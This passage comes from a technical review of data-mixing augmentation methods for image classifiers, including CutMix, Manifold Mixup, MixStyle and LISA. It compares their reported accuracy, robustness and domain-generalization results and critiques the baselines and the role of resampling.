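| Method | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, Swin-T | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 78.0 | 78.4 | 70.0 | 76.8 |
| CutMix | 78.2 | 80.6 | 69.0 | 77.2 |
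| SaliencyMix | 79.1 | 80.4 | 69.2 | 77.1 |
| Puzzle Mix | 81.1 | 80.3 | 70.1 | 77.5 |
| AutoMix | 82.0 | 82.7 | 70.5 | 77.9 |
| AdAutoMix | 82.3 | 84.3 | 70.9 | 78.0 |

SaliencyMix and CutMix are again close on ImageNet. The learned mixers have the highest accuracy in every column, and they raise the accuracy of the small ResNet-18 on ImageNet, while CutMix lowers it. For ResNet-50, AdAutoMix gains 1.2 points over no mixing and 0.9 over CutMix.

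The large differences for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, measured after 800 epochs, depend on the training schedule. The paper's robustness test appears to use networks trained for 200 epochs, since AdAutoMix's clean accuracy there matches its 200-epoch result. In that test, CutMix has a clean accuracy of 79.5%, while Puzzle Mix and AutoMix both have 80.0%. Puzzle Mix therefore leads CutMix by half a point, compared with three points after 800 epochs. Longer training seems to help the more elaborate methods and hurt CutMix, much as prolonged training hurt Mixup in the experiments of Liu and colleagues.

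Other settings matter as well. Uddin and colleagues used five times the weight decay, and their ResNet-18 reached 80.6% with plain CutMix after 200 epochs, higher than AutoMix's 80.0%. Some of a mixing method's apparent advantage over CutMix may therefore come from a setting that suits CutMix badly.

### Mixing an image with its own salient parts

Two methods from 2026 avoid the labelling problem by taking the salient patches from the same image. Islam and colleagues build an S²-FracMix image as follows.

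1. Pick random patches at half and a quarter of the image's width and height, and keep those with enough salient pixels.
2. Blend a fractal picture into each patch at 20% strength.
3. Rotate the salient pixels by up to 30 degrees and blur the rest.
4. Enlarge the patches to the size of the image and average them with the original, using a random weight.

The label stays the same. The paper reports accuracies of 82.7% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and 78.5% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. It takes the competing figures from the AdAutoMix paper instead of rerunning those methods.

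The full method is only partly label-preserving, however, because for each training image it chooses at random between the procedure above, Mixup, CutMix and ResizeMix, which pastes a shrunken image into another. Islam and colleagues report that this combination adds 0.05 to 0.4 points, but two of their own CIFAR-100 results fall outside that range. The label-preserving part alone gave 81.7% with ResNet-18 and 82.2% with the larger ResNeXt-50, while the full combination gave 82.7% and 84.9%. On ResNeXt-50, most of the improvement therefore came from adding the label-mixing methods, and the label-preserving part alone was two points behind AdAutoMix.

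*InstructMixup* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) adds a generative model that edits the salient patches before training, for instance by changing their texture or lighting. A pretrained classifier then discards any edit it assigns to a different class. The paper reports 82.9% accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and 78.7% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

These numbers need independent confirmation. Across 20 combinations of network and dataset in the main comparison, InstructMixup's gain over S²-FracMix is exactly 0.20 points in 18 cases and 0.30 in the other two. Gains between separately trained networks would normally vary more. Four results for fine-tuning the pretrained models CLIP and DINOv2 are also identical to the S²-FracMix results in the earlier paper.

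The reported processing time is also incomplete. Islam and colleagues give 2.83 minutes for producing the augmented CIFAR-100 images, compared with 198 minutes for training a ResNet-50. The components they list add up to 3.26 minutes and leave out the generative editing, which is probably the slowest step.

### Accuracy on corrupted images

Qin and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100-C with 19 types of corruption instead of the usual 15. Islam and colleagues repeated those results exactly and added their own for S²-FracMix. The comparison also includes FMix, which mixes two images with random, irregularly shaped masks and does not use saliency.

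| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 79.45 | 46.66 | 32.79 |
| FMix | 78.91 | 50.58 | 28.33 |
| Puzzle Mix | 79.96 | 51.04 | 28.92 |
| AutoMix | 80.02 | 50.75 | 29.27 |
| AdAutoMix | 81.55 | 51.44 | 30.11 |
| S²-FracMix | 82.74 | 53.84 | 28.90 |

Neither paper tests a network trained without mixing here, so the table can't show whether any of these methods improves corruption robustness over ordinary training. CutMix is a poor substitute for that baseline because it did slightly worse than ordinary training on CIFAR-10-C in the AugMix paper. If a ResNet-18 trained without mixing scored 50% on this test, Puzzle Mix would be one point better and CutMix more than three points worse.

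The methods can still be compared with each other, but the comparison gives little evidence that saliency helps. Puzzle Mix beats CutMix by 4.4 points on corrupted images, but FMix, which uses random masks, beats CutMix by 3.9. The shape of the mask may matter more than what it selects. S²-FracMix is 2.8 points ahead of Puzzle Mix on both clean and corrupted images, so it is more accurate overall but loses as much accuracy to corruption as Puzzle Mix does.

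Islam and colleagues also report a test that follows the PixMix evaluation, again without an unmixed baseline. The corruption errors are 51.5% for CutMix, 48.0% for Mixup, 35.4% for AugMix, 30.5% for PixMix and 27.8% for S²-FracMix. The S²-FracMix figure is far below the 46.2% error implied by the CIFAR-100-C table, and Islam and colleagues don't identify the network or dataset used to obtain it.

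Following Co-Mixup, Islam and colleagues tested InstructMixup's robustness only to Gaussian noise and random replacement of image content. They call this test ImageNet-C, but it is not the standard benchmark of that name. With noise, ResNet-50's error was 29.1% without mixing, 27.1% with CutMix, 26.1% with Puzzle Mix and 23.6% with InstructMixup. With replacement, CutMix raised the error from 41.7% to 46.2%, while Puzzle Mix lowered it to 39.2% and InstructMixup to 37.7%. InstructMixup also lowered error on clean images by 2.5 points, which could account for nearly half of its 5.5-point improvement on noise and more than half of its 4-point improvement on replacement.

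## Mixing hidden features and feature statistics

Mixup and CutMix combine two images before the network processes them, but images can also be combined inside the network. Each layer outputs numbers called activations, or hidden features, and deeper layers respond to larger and more complex patterns. Manifold Mixup and Noisy Feature Mixup average the activations of two images and mix their labels. MixStyle keeps the label and mixes only the mean and standard deviation of each group of activations, which largely reflect an image's style. In tests on unfamiliar styles such as sketches and cartoons, MixStyle raised accuracy and Manifold Mixup lowered it.

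### Manifold Mixup

*Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) splits the network at layer $k$ into an early part $g_k$ and a late part $f_k$. Each training step goes as follows.

1. Pick a layer $k$ at random from a list of eligible layers, which can include the input.
2. Run two batches of images through the network as far as layer $k$.
3. Draw λ from Beta(α, α) and average the activations and the labels:

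$$\tilde{g}=\lambda\,g_k(x)+(1-\lambda)\,g_k(x'),\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y+(1-\lambda)y'$$

4. Run the mixed activations through the remaining layers and compute the loss.
5. Update all the weights, including those before layer $k$.

Pairing works as in Mixup, and every pair in a batch shares the same layer and λ. If the input is the only eligible layer, the method is ordinary Mixup.

Mixup averages the images as they are, but with Manifold Mixup, the early layers can learn activations that are easier to mix. Verma and colleagues tested whether this matters by stopping the gradients at the mixing layer. This raised the error of a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 2.95% to 4.33%, compared with 4.83% without mixing. What the early layers learn from mixing therefore seems to matter a lot, although stopping the gradients also gave them fewer updates.

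### Why mixing activations might flatten the classes

An equal blend of the activations from a cat image and a dog image might land at the same point as a blend of a different cat and dog labeled 95% dog. The network can make only one prediction at that point, so it can't match both labels. With Manifold Mixup, the early layers can remove the conflict by rearranging the activations so that images of one class don't differ along directions that lead to another class. Verma and colleagues call this flattening because each class then varies in fewer directions.

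Their proof constructs a solution that fits every blend. Let the mixing layer have $D$ units and let there be $K$ classes. If $D\geq K-1$, the early layers can send every image of class $c$ to a single point $h_c$, chosen so that some linear map turns each point into the right label: $A^\top h_c+b=y_c$. For any two classes $c$ and $c'$,

$$A^\top\big(\lambda h_c+(1-\lambda)h_{c'}\big)+b=\lambda y_c+(1-\lambda)y_{c'}$$

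so the map also gives every blend its exact label. Images of one class can still differ from each other, but only in the $D-K+1$ directions that the map ignores. With 12 units and 10 classes, there are 3 such directions. With 9 units there are none, and each class collapses to a point.

The argument holds only if early layers can send any training image to any point, late layers can compute any function, and training reaches the minimum. The first condition is unrealistic when mixing happens close to the input. The result is also weak for wide layers. With 512 units and 10 classes, each class can still vary in 503 directions. The paper says that most directions would be empty in wider layers, but this doesn't follow from the formula.

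In practice, the flattening was stronger than the theorem requires. Verma and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on MNIST and measured each class's singular values, which show how much its activations vary along different directions. In the first hidden layer, the sum of all singular values except the largest was 78.7 without mixing, 66.9 with Mixup and 41.0 with Manifold Mixup. Weight decay and dropout had little effect on this sum. The methods showed no clear difference when all classes were analysed together, so the flattening happened within classes.

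### Manifold Mixup compared with Mixup

Verma and colleagues found Manifold Mixup clearly better than Mixup, but later comparisons in the CutMix paper and in *Noisy Feature Mixup* (Lim, Erichson and colleagues, 2021) found little difference.

| Paper | Dataset and network | No mixing, error (%) | Mixup, error (%) | Manifold Mixup, error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues | CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 4.83 | 3.82 | 2.95 |
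| Verma and colleagues | CIFAR-100, PreAct ResNet-18 | 24.01 | 22.11 | 20.34 |
| Verma and colleagues | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 21.72 | 18.89 | 18.04 |
| Yun and colleagues | CIFAR-10, PyramidNet-200 | 3.85 | 3.09 | 3.15 |
| Yun and colleagues | CIFAR-100, PyramidNet-200 | 16.45 | 15.63 | 16.14 |
| Yun and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 23.68 | 22.58 | 22.50 |
| Lim and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
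| Lim and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-18 | 23.1 | 19.7 | 20.3 |

The ImageNet difference of 0.08 points is 40 of the 50,000 validation images, effectively a tie. On CIFAR-100, Manifold Mixup did worse than Mixup in both later papers. But when Yun and colleagues added Cutout to each method, Manifold Mixup did better, with 15.09% error against 15.46% for Mixup.

The choice of α explains only part of the disagreement. Verma and colleagues used α = 2 for Manifold Mixup on CIFAR, while both later papers used 1. In a separate 2,000-epoch test on CIFAR-10 by Verma and colleagues, Manifold Mixup had 2.8% error at α = 2 and 3.0% at α = 1, while Mixup's best result at any α was 3.2%. Manifold Mixup was still ahead at α = 1, but by much less than in the table.

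The choice of layers may matter more. Verma and colleagues varied the layers in a PreAct ResNet-18, again training for 2,000 epochs. Here, blocks are successive groups of layers.

| Eligible layers | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 76.4 |
| Input only (Mixup) | 96.7 | 78.2 |
| Block 1 only | 96.1 | 78.7 |
| Input, blocks 1 and 2 | 97.2 | 79.6 |
| Input, blocks 1 to 3 | 96.9 | 80.2 |
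| Blocks 2 and 3 | 95.3 | 76.5 |

Mixing only after the second and third blocks gave no real gain, which agrees with the 2017 Mixup paper's finding that blending deeper features hardly helps. This fits poorly with the flattening argument, since deeper layers are where the network can rearrange the classes most freely. Mixing at several depths, including the input, seems to work better. Yun and colleagues describe mixing at a randomly chosen internal feature map. If they left out the input, that could explain some of their weaker results.

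Verma and colleagues also tested CIFAR-100 networks on transformed images. On images rotated by up to 20 degrees, PreAct ResNet-34 had 53.0% accuracy without mixing, 55.6% with Mixup and 60.1% with Manifold Mixup. Manifold Mixup therefore gained 7.1 points over no mixing, but it had already gained 5.2 points on unrotated images. When the test images showed only the central 60% of the picture's width and height, enlarged, Manifold Mixup lowered accuracy from 12.7% to 11.5%.

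### Noisy Feature Mixup

Noisy Feature Mixup adds one step to Manifold Mixup. After averaging the activations, it multiplies and shifts each one by random amounts:

$$\tilde{g}_{\text{noisy}}=(1+\sigma_{\text{mult}}\,\xi_{\text{mult}})\odot\tilde{g}+\sigma_{\text{add}}\,\xi_{\text{add}}$$

The ξ terms are random numbers drawn separately for each activation, and the two σ settings control their strength. Lim and colleagues normally use 0.2 for the multiplicative noise and 0.4 for the additive noise. If the mixed activation is 2 and the random numbers are 0.5 and −1, the result is 1.1 × 2 − 0.4 = 1.8. The noise doesn't affect the label.

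The noise fills a gap in Mixup's gradient penalty, which covers only the directions in which training images differ. Lim and colleagues show that, for small amounts of mixing and noise, independent additive noise contributes the further penalty

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{add}}^2}{2n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\lVert\nabla_k f(g_k(x_i))\rVert^2$$

where $\nabla_k f$ is the gradient with respect to the activations at layer $k$. This penalizes sensitivity in every direction. The multiplicative noise adds a similar penalty that gives more weight to large activations.

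The experimental results are consistent with this. The table shows ResNet-18 accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. White noise changes every pixel by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white.

| Training | Clean (%) | White noise, level 0.3 (%) | Salt-and-pepper, level 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| Noisy images, no mixing | 94.4 | 71.2 | 64.9 |
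| Mixup | 95.6 | 71.8 | 55.2 |
| Manifold Mixup | 95.7 | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| CutMix | 96.3 | 32.4 | 54.7 |
| Noisy Feature Mixup | 95.4 | 83.0 | 73.3 |

Noisy Feature Mixup beat both noise alone and mixing alone by a wide margin on noisy images, and its clean accuracy was only 0.3 points below Manifold Mixup's. On CIFAR-100, it had the best clean accuracy as well, at 80.9%. The gains were smaller with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where accuracy under moderate white noise (level 0.25) was 67.0% for the baseline, 70.3% for Manifold Mixup and 72.0% for Noisy Feature Mixup. Each ImageNet figure comes from a single training run.

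These tests favour a method that trains on noise. The salt-and-pepper result shows some transfer to a different kind of noise, but is little evidence of robustness to blur, fog or compression. Lim and colleagues also tested on six selected corruptions from CIFAR-10-C. Noisy Feature Mixup was best on the four noise types but only about level with the other methods on snow, so an average over the six would overstate its robustness to corruption in general. *ShuffleMix* (2023) adds the same noise to features that are partly mixed and partly unchanged, and NoisyMix combines noisy feature mixing with AugMix.

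### MixStyle: mixing style and keeping the label

In domain generalization, a model trains on several domains and then has to classify images from a domain it has never seen. For example, it might learn to recognize dogs from photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then be tested on sketches. *Domain Generalization with MixStyle* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem by combining the training images' styles inside the network to create new ones.

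A convolutional layer applies many filters to an image, and the responses of one filter at every position form a channel. Earlier research on style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another, had found that the mean and standard deviation of each channel carry much of an image's style. The pattern of high and low values within the channel carries more of its content. MixStyle therefore removes a channel's own mean and standard deviation, then puts back a mixture of its own and another image's:

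$$\text{MixStyle}(x)=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\beta$$

$$\gamma=\lambda\sigma(x)+(1-\lambda)\sigma(x'),\qquad \beta=\lambda\mu(x)+(1-\lambda)\mu(x')$$

If a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, an activation of 3 is one standard deviation above the mean. Suppose the same channel in the other image has mean 5 and standard deviation 3. With λ = 0.8, the mixed mean is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6 and the mixed standard deviation is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the new activation is 2.6 + 1.4 = 4.0. It is still one standard deviation above the mean, so the channel's pattern hasn't changed. The original label can stay because none of the other image's pattern enters the mixture.

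Zhou and colleagues apply MixStyle to half of the training batches and turn it off at test time. Each image's partner comes from a different domain if the domains are known, and otherwise from anywhere in the batch. They use α = 0.1, which in Mixup would leave most images nearly unmixed. In MixStyle, a λ close to 0 gives an image almost all of its partner's style, so a small α still changes many images substantially. Replacing the style completely worked nearly as well as mixing, with 82.1% accuracy on the PACS dataset compared with 82.8% for mixing.

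### Results on unseen domains

PACS contains 9,991 images of seven classes in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three domains and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each domain. The figures are percent accuracy on the test domain.

| Method | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 77.0 | 75.9 | 96.0 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
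| Mixup | 76.8 | 74.9 | 95.8 | 66.6 | 78.5 |
| CutMix | 74.6 | 71.8 | 95.6 | 65.3 | 76.8 |
| Manifold Mixup | 75.6 | 70.1 | 93.5 | 65.4 | 76.2 |
| MixStyle, random partners | 82.3 | 79.0 | 96.3 | 73.8 | 82.8 |
| MixStyle, partners from other domains | 84.1 | 78.8 | 96.1 | 75.9 | 83.7 |

MixStyle improved accuracy most on art and sketches and hardly at all on photographs, where accuracy was already high. All three label-mixing methods did worse than no mixing. But Zhou and colleagues used the settings recommended in those methods' papers instead of tuning them for PACS, so tuning might have reduced the losses.

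MixStyle helped much less on Office-Home, which has about 15,500 images of 65 kinds of everyday object in four domains (art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs). It raised average accuracy from 64.7% to 65.5%, while Manifold Mixup lowered it to 62.8%. All of the gain came from clip art, where accuracy rose from 49.4% to 53.4%. Accuracy on each of the other three domains fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points. MixStyle may therefore help only when the domains differ mainly in the kind of style that feature statistics capture.

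The choice of layers matters even more for MixStyle than for Manifold Mixup. PACS accuracy was 79.5% without mixing, 80.1% with MixStyle after the first of a ResNet's four blocks, 81.6% after the first two and 82.8% after the first three. Adding it after the fourth as well lowered accuracy to 75.6%. After the fourth block, the network averages each channel and passes the averages to the classifier, so the channel means there have to carry information about the class. Mixing them changes the image's content while the label stays the same.

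An extended version, *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021), also mixes the statistics of labelled images with those of unlabelled images, which it labels using the network's own predictions.

A successor called EFDMix (exact feature distribution mixing) mixes all the values in a channel instead of only two statistics. *Test-Time Style Shifting* (2023) gives its formula, which pairs the smallest activation in one image with the smallest in the other, and so on up to the largest. Suppose a channel has the values 1, 2 and 3, and its partner has 4, 5 and 12. With λ = 0.8, EFDMix gives 1.6, 2.6 and 4.8. MixStyle gives about 1.3, 3.0 and 4.7, which are still evenly spaced, so they don't reflect the partner's unusually large top value. In both methods, a channel's mean stays between the means of the two images, so neither can produce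 a style far outside the range of the training data.

### The DomainBed objection

MixStyle's gains depend on the baseline. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that domain-generalization methods were hard to compare fairly because papers used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. They also stressed the need for a strong ERM baseline, meaning ordinary training on all the source domains together. They built a common test, DomainBed, with seven datasets and nine training methods. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random hyperparameter settings, and they repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

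With settings chosen using held-out images from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy over the seven datasets, and Mixup between images from different domains averaged 67.1%. The best method, CORAL, which makes the features of different domains statistically similar, averaged 67.2%. Mixup beat ERM on Office-Home, 69.0% to 67.5%, but was worse on PACS, 84.3% to 85.7%.

DomainBed's ERM result on PACS is higher than MixStyle's 83.7%, but the two are not comparable because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger ResNet-50, tuned its settings, and randomly changed the colours of training images or turned them grey. These colour changes also alter style, so they might provide some of the same benefit as MixStyle, which the study predates and so didn't test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that other methods might beat ERM with the same advantages. They also question whether the datasets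 are realistic, since anyone who needs to classify cartoons could label a few.

Later papers claim to beat ERM on DomainBed, though the margin depends on which ERM result they use. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports PACS accuracies of 83.8% for ERM, 85.5% for Fishr, which matches gradients across domains, and 86.4% for SAGM, which favours solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. SAGM's lead would shrink from 2.6 points to 0.7 against ERM's 2020 result of 85.7%, and Fishr would be slightly behind.

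Researchers also disagree about how to choose the settings. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports beating ERM on all the real-image datasets, but it chooses settings using images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this valid for benchmarking, because the test domain is supposed to be unseen. *Moment Alignment* (2025) defends it as more realistic, since few people would deploy a model without checking it on some data from the new domain. That is a reasonable point about practice, but someone with labelled images from the new domain could also train on them, which is a different and easier problem.

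*DGSAM* (2025) also reports how much accuracy varies across test domains, because DomainBed's averages don't show whether a method helps in every domain. On Office-Home, for example, MixStyle's small average gain came from one of the four domains.

Papers were still examining the baseline in 2026. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites DomainBed's finding as the motivation for a similar test on models that combine several types of data. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that its new method beat ERM on every PACS domain when most of a ResNet-18 was frozen. When the whole network was trained and photographs were the unseen domain, the new method had 95.0% accuracy and ERM had 95.1%. That comparison covers only the easiest PACS domain, which leaves little room for improvement. These results concern other methods, so they don't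 show how much of MixStyle's gain would remain against a well-tuned ERM.

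## Choosing which training pairs to mix under dataset shift

Mixup normally pairs training images at random. If the training data contain a misleading pattern, most of the blends contain it too, and the network can still learn it. Selective mixing chooses pairs by class and domain so that the blends contradict the pattern. This has brought large gains on datasets with such patterns. However, part of the gain, and sometimes all of it, comes from showing the network rare kinds of images more often, which doesn't require mixing.

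### A spurious correlation in Waterbirds

A spurious correlation is a link between a class and something irrelevant that holds in the training data but not elsewhere. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset to study this problem. Each image shows a bird pasted onto a picture of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. The 4,795 training images include 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images but wrong on every image in the two rare groups.

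The test set has a different balance of groups, as *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) notes, so the background is a less reliable guide there. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the model classifies worst. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), ERM reached 98.1% accuracy with the groups weighted as in training, 88.1% with equal weights and 70.7% on the worst group. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) reports that an ERM network classified every training group perfectly but still failed on new images of waterbirds on land. The network had probably memorized the 56 such images in its training set.

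### LISA's two pairing rules

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed LISA ("learning invariant predictors with selective augmentation"), which blends images with Mixup or CutMix but uses one of two rules to restrict which images can be paired. In the Waterbirds dataset, the domain is the background.

- **Same class, different domain.** A waterbird on water gets a waterbird on land as its partner. The blend shows both backgrounds, but its label is still 100% waterbird, so the background tells the network nothing about the label.
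- **Same domain, different class.** A waterbird on water gets a landbird on water. The label changes with the mixing coefficient while the background stays watery, so only the birds can explain the label.

Random pairing does not reliably break the link between background and label. When it combines a landbird with a waterbird, 90% of the pairs are a landbird on land and a waterbird on water. At λ = 0.7, such a blend is 70% landbird and 70% land, so the background still predicts the label.

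In linear regression, Mixup with random pairs gives the same solution as ERM, so the model relies on the background just as much as it does under ERM. Yao and colleagues prove that LISA has a lower worst-group error than either method in a simplified linear model, given enough data. The proof requires a strong spurious correlation, small minority groups and a difference between the classes that is the same in both domains.

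At each training step, LISA picks one of the two rules at random, with a probability tuned for each dataset. Yao and colleagues used the rules equally often on Waterbirds. They recommend the same-class rule when there are many domains or the spurious correlation is weak, and the same-domain rule when the correlation is strong. They draw λ from Beta(2, 2), so the fainter image makes up 31% of the mix on average.

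### Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds

Yao and colleagues trained a pretrained ResNet-50 three times with each method. Upweighting multiplies the loss on images from small groups, and GroupDRO concentrates training on the groups with the highest loss.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.0 | 63.7 |
| Mixup | 81.0 | 56.2 |
| Upweighting, no mixing | 95.1 | 88.0 |
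| Mixup with upweighting | 92.1 | 85.6 |
| Mixing within each group, with upweighting | 91.4 | 87.1 |
| GroupDRO | 91.8 | 90.6 |
| LISA | 91.8 | 89.2 |

LISA's worst-group accuracy was 25.5 points above ERM's, but upweighting alone gained 24.3. The 1.2-point difference means little because the upweighting result had a standard deviation of 1.3 points between runs. LISA also drew a separate batch from each group in this experiment, so the network trained on the rare groups far more often than under ERM. The comparison with ERM therefore doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

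Mixing seems to have helped more on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits where the task is to recognize blond hair and the spurious cue is gender. Worst-group accuracy was 83.3% with upweighting alone and 89.3% with LISA. But upweighting combined with Mixup on random pairs reached 88.0%, so choosing the pairs added only 1.3 points.

Yao and colleagues also made all the groups the same size before training. On Waterbirds, accuracy was then 88.1% with ERM, 88.2% with Mixup and 87.1% with LISA. They take this as evidence that LISA works by removing spurious correlations, since it has no advantage once the correlation is gone. But ERM on balanced groups came within about a point of LISA's original 89.2%, so balancing the groups may be enough without mixing. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, subsampling the larger groups similarly raised worst-group accuracy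 from 70.7% to 88.1% without any mixing.

### Accuracy at a new hospital

WILDS is a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts. One of them, Camelyon17, contains about 450,000 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. Models train on images from three of the hospitals, are validated on images from a fourth, and are tested on images from the fifth.

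Yao and colleagues found that matching pairs by class alone worked best here, so LISA applied CutMix to images with the same label, regardless of hospital. Over ten runs, average accuracy at the fifth hospital was 70.3% with ERM, 71.2% with random pairs, 75.5% with pairs from the same class and hospital, and 77.1% with LISA. The standard deviation across runs was about 6.5 points for both ERM and LISA. LISA's 6.8-point gain over ERM is a little more than twice its standard error, but its lead over pairs from the same class and hospital could easily be chance.

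The training data contain almost no link between hospital and tumour, so LISA's gain here can't come from breaking one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association is 0.0004, compared with 0.87 between background and bird type in Waterbirds. Mixing images of the same class may therefore help even without such a link to break. But at the fourth hospital, LISA's accuracy was 81.8%, below ERM's 84.9%.

On RxRx1, another WILDS dataset, the task is to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a group of cells received. Mixing random pairs lowered accuracy on new experimental batches from 29.9% with ERM to 26.5%, while mixing same-class pairs raised it to 31.9%.

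### How choosing pairs resamples the data

In *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2024) point out that choosing pairs also changes how often the network sees each kind of image. Suppose a training set has 90 landbirds and 10 waterbirds, and every image gets a partner from the other class. The partners are 90 waterbirds and 10 landbirds, so the pairs contain 100 of each class, and the 90/10 split becomes 50/50. Each waterbird appears ten times on average, and this rebalancing would happen even if the pairs weren't blended.

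With more than two classes, the shares become more even but not equal. Let $p_i$ be the original share of class $i$ among $C$ classes, and suppose the partner is equally likely to come from any other class. The class's share among all the images used, $q_i$, then satisfies

$$q_i-\frac1C=\frac{C-2}{2(C-1)}\left(p_i-\frac1C\right)$$

With two classes, the imbalance disappears. With three, it shrinks to a quarter of its original size, so a class's share falls from 80% to 45%. With hundreds of classes, it shrinks to about half its original size.

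LISA's rules have a similar effect on the groups in Waterbirds. The percentages below are calculated from the group sizes, assuming that the first image in each pair is drawn at random from the whole training set. They are within two percentage points of the shares that Teney and colleagues measured.

| Group | Training set (%) | Same class, different background (%) | Same background, different class (%) |
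|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0 | 38.4 | 37.1 |
| Landbird on water | 3.8 | 38.4 | 12.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2 | 11.6 | 37.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0 | 11.6 | 12.9 |

Under either rule, the background no longer predicts the bird type, even before blending. The same-background rule also makes the two classes equally common by using each of the 56 waterbirds on land about 63 times per pass through the data.

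### Separating resampling from mixing

To measure the effects of resampling and mixing separately, Teney and colleagues selected pairs as usual but left the images unmixed, dropping half of them at random to keep the batch size the same. Any difference from ERM must then come from resampling, and any further difference after blending the pairs comes from mixing. They tested five datasets on which earlier work had reported gains from selective mixing, with nine runs per method in the main experiments.

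| Dataset | Task | Effect of selection alone | What mixing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird or waterbird | Large gain | Nothing |
| Yearbook portraits | Male or female | Gain from different-class pairs | Gain from same-class pairs |
| Preprint titles | One of 172 subject categories | Gain | Further gain |
| Hospital records | Readmission within 15 days | Gain from different-class pairs | Small gain at most |
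| CivilComments | Toxic or non-toxic comment | Large gain | Nothing with the best pairing rule |

On Waterbirds, the best version of selective mixing paired images of different classes that shared a background. It did no better than sampling all four groups equally often. Mixup with random pairs did worse than ERM, as it did in Yao and colleagues' experiments.

The yearbook portraits give the clearest evidence that mixing itself can help. Pairing images of the same class leaves the class frequencies unchanged, and it improved accuracy over ERM only when the paired images were mixed. The best result came from sampling the two classes equally and mixing within each class, so the effects of sampling and mixing added up.

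On the preprint titles, sampling all classes equally severely hurt performance because the class frequencies in the real test data were closer to the original ones than to equal ones. Selective mixing still helped, possibly because it only partly evens out the frequencies when there are so many classes. A model trained with the test set's class frequencies did better still. Training this way requires knowing those frequencies, but the result supports the idea that much of the improvement came from matching them.

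If resampling is responsible, selective mixing should reduce accuracy when the test data are less balanced than the training data. Teney and colleagues tested this by swapping the training and test sets of the yearbook data. The original task trains on portraits from 1930–1970 and tests on portraits from 1970–2010, when the numbers of men and women were more even. After the swap, the methods that had helped on the original task reduced accuracy. Although the swap changed the training photographs as well as the class balance, the result matched the prediction from resampling.

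The share of the overall gain that comes from resampling is less settled. In the abstract of the 2023 preprint, Teney and colleagues credited resampling with "much" of the improvement in earlier work, but they changed this to "some" in the 2024 version. The 2024 paper also lists CivilComments among the datasets where mixing is useful, even though its best pairing rule worked better there without mixing. Only two of the paper's five datasets contain images, and neither is Camelyon17. Resampling can't explain LISA's result on Camelyon17, because choosing partners by class alone leaves the frequencies of both classes and hospitals unchanged on average.

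### Replies and tests from 2025 and 2026

*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) accepts that resampling often performs almost as well as selective mixing, but cites earlier evidence that mixing also improves the features a network learns. This is a reasonable objection to the main Waterbirds experiment by Teney and colleagues, which trained only a final linear classifier on fixed features, so mixing could not improve them. However, Teney and colleagues also retrained the whole network with a few of the methods and got similar results.

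The choice of pairs may matter outside image classification too. *Selective Mixup for Debiasing Question Selection in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2025) compared three pairing rules for systems that choose exam questions to suit each student. Pairs that contradicted the bias in the data gave the most stable improvements. But all three versions mixed their pairs, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of mixing and resampling.

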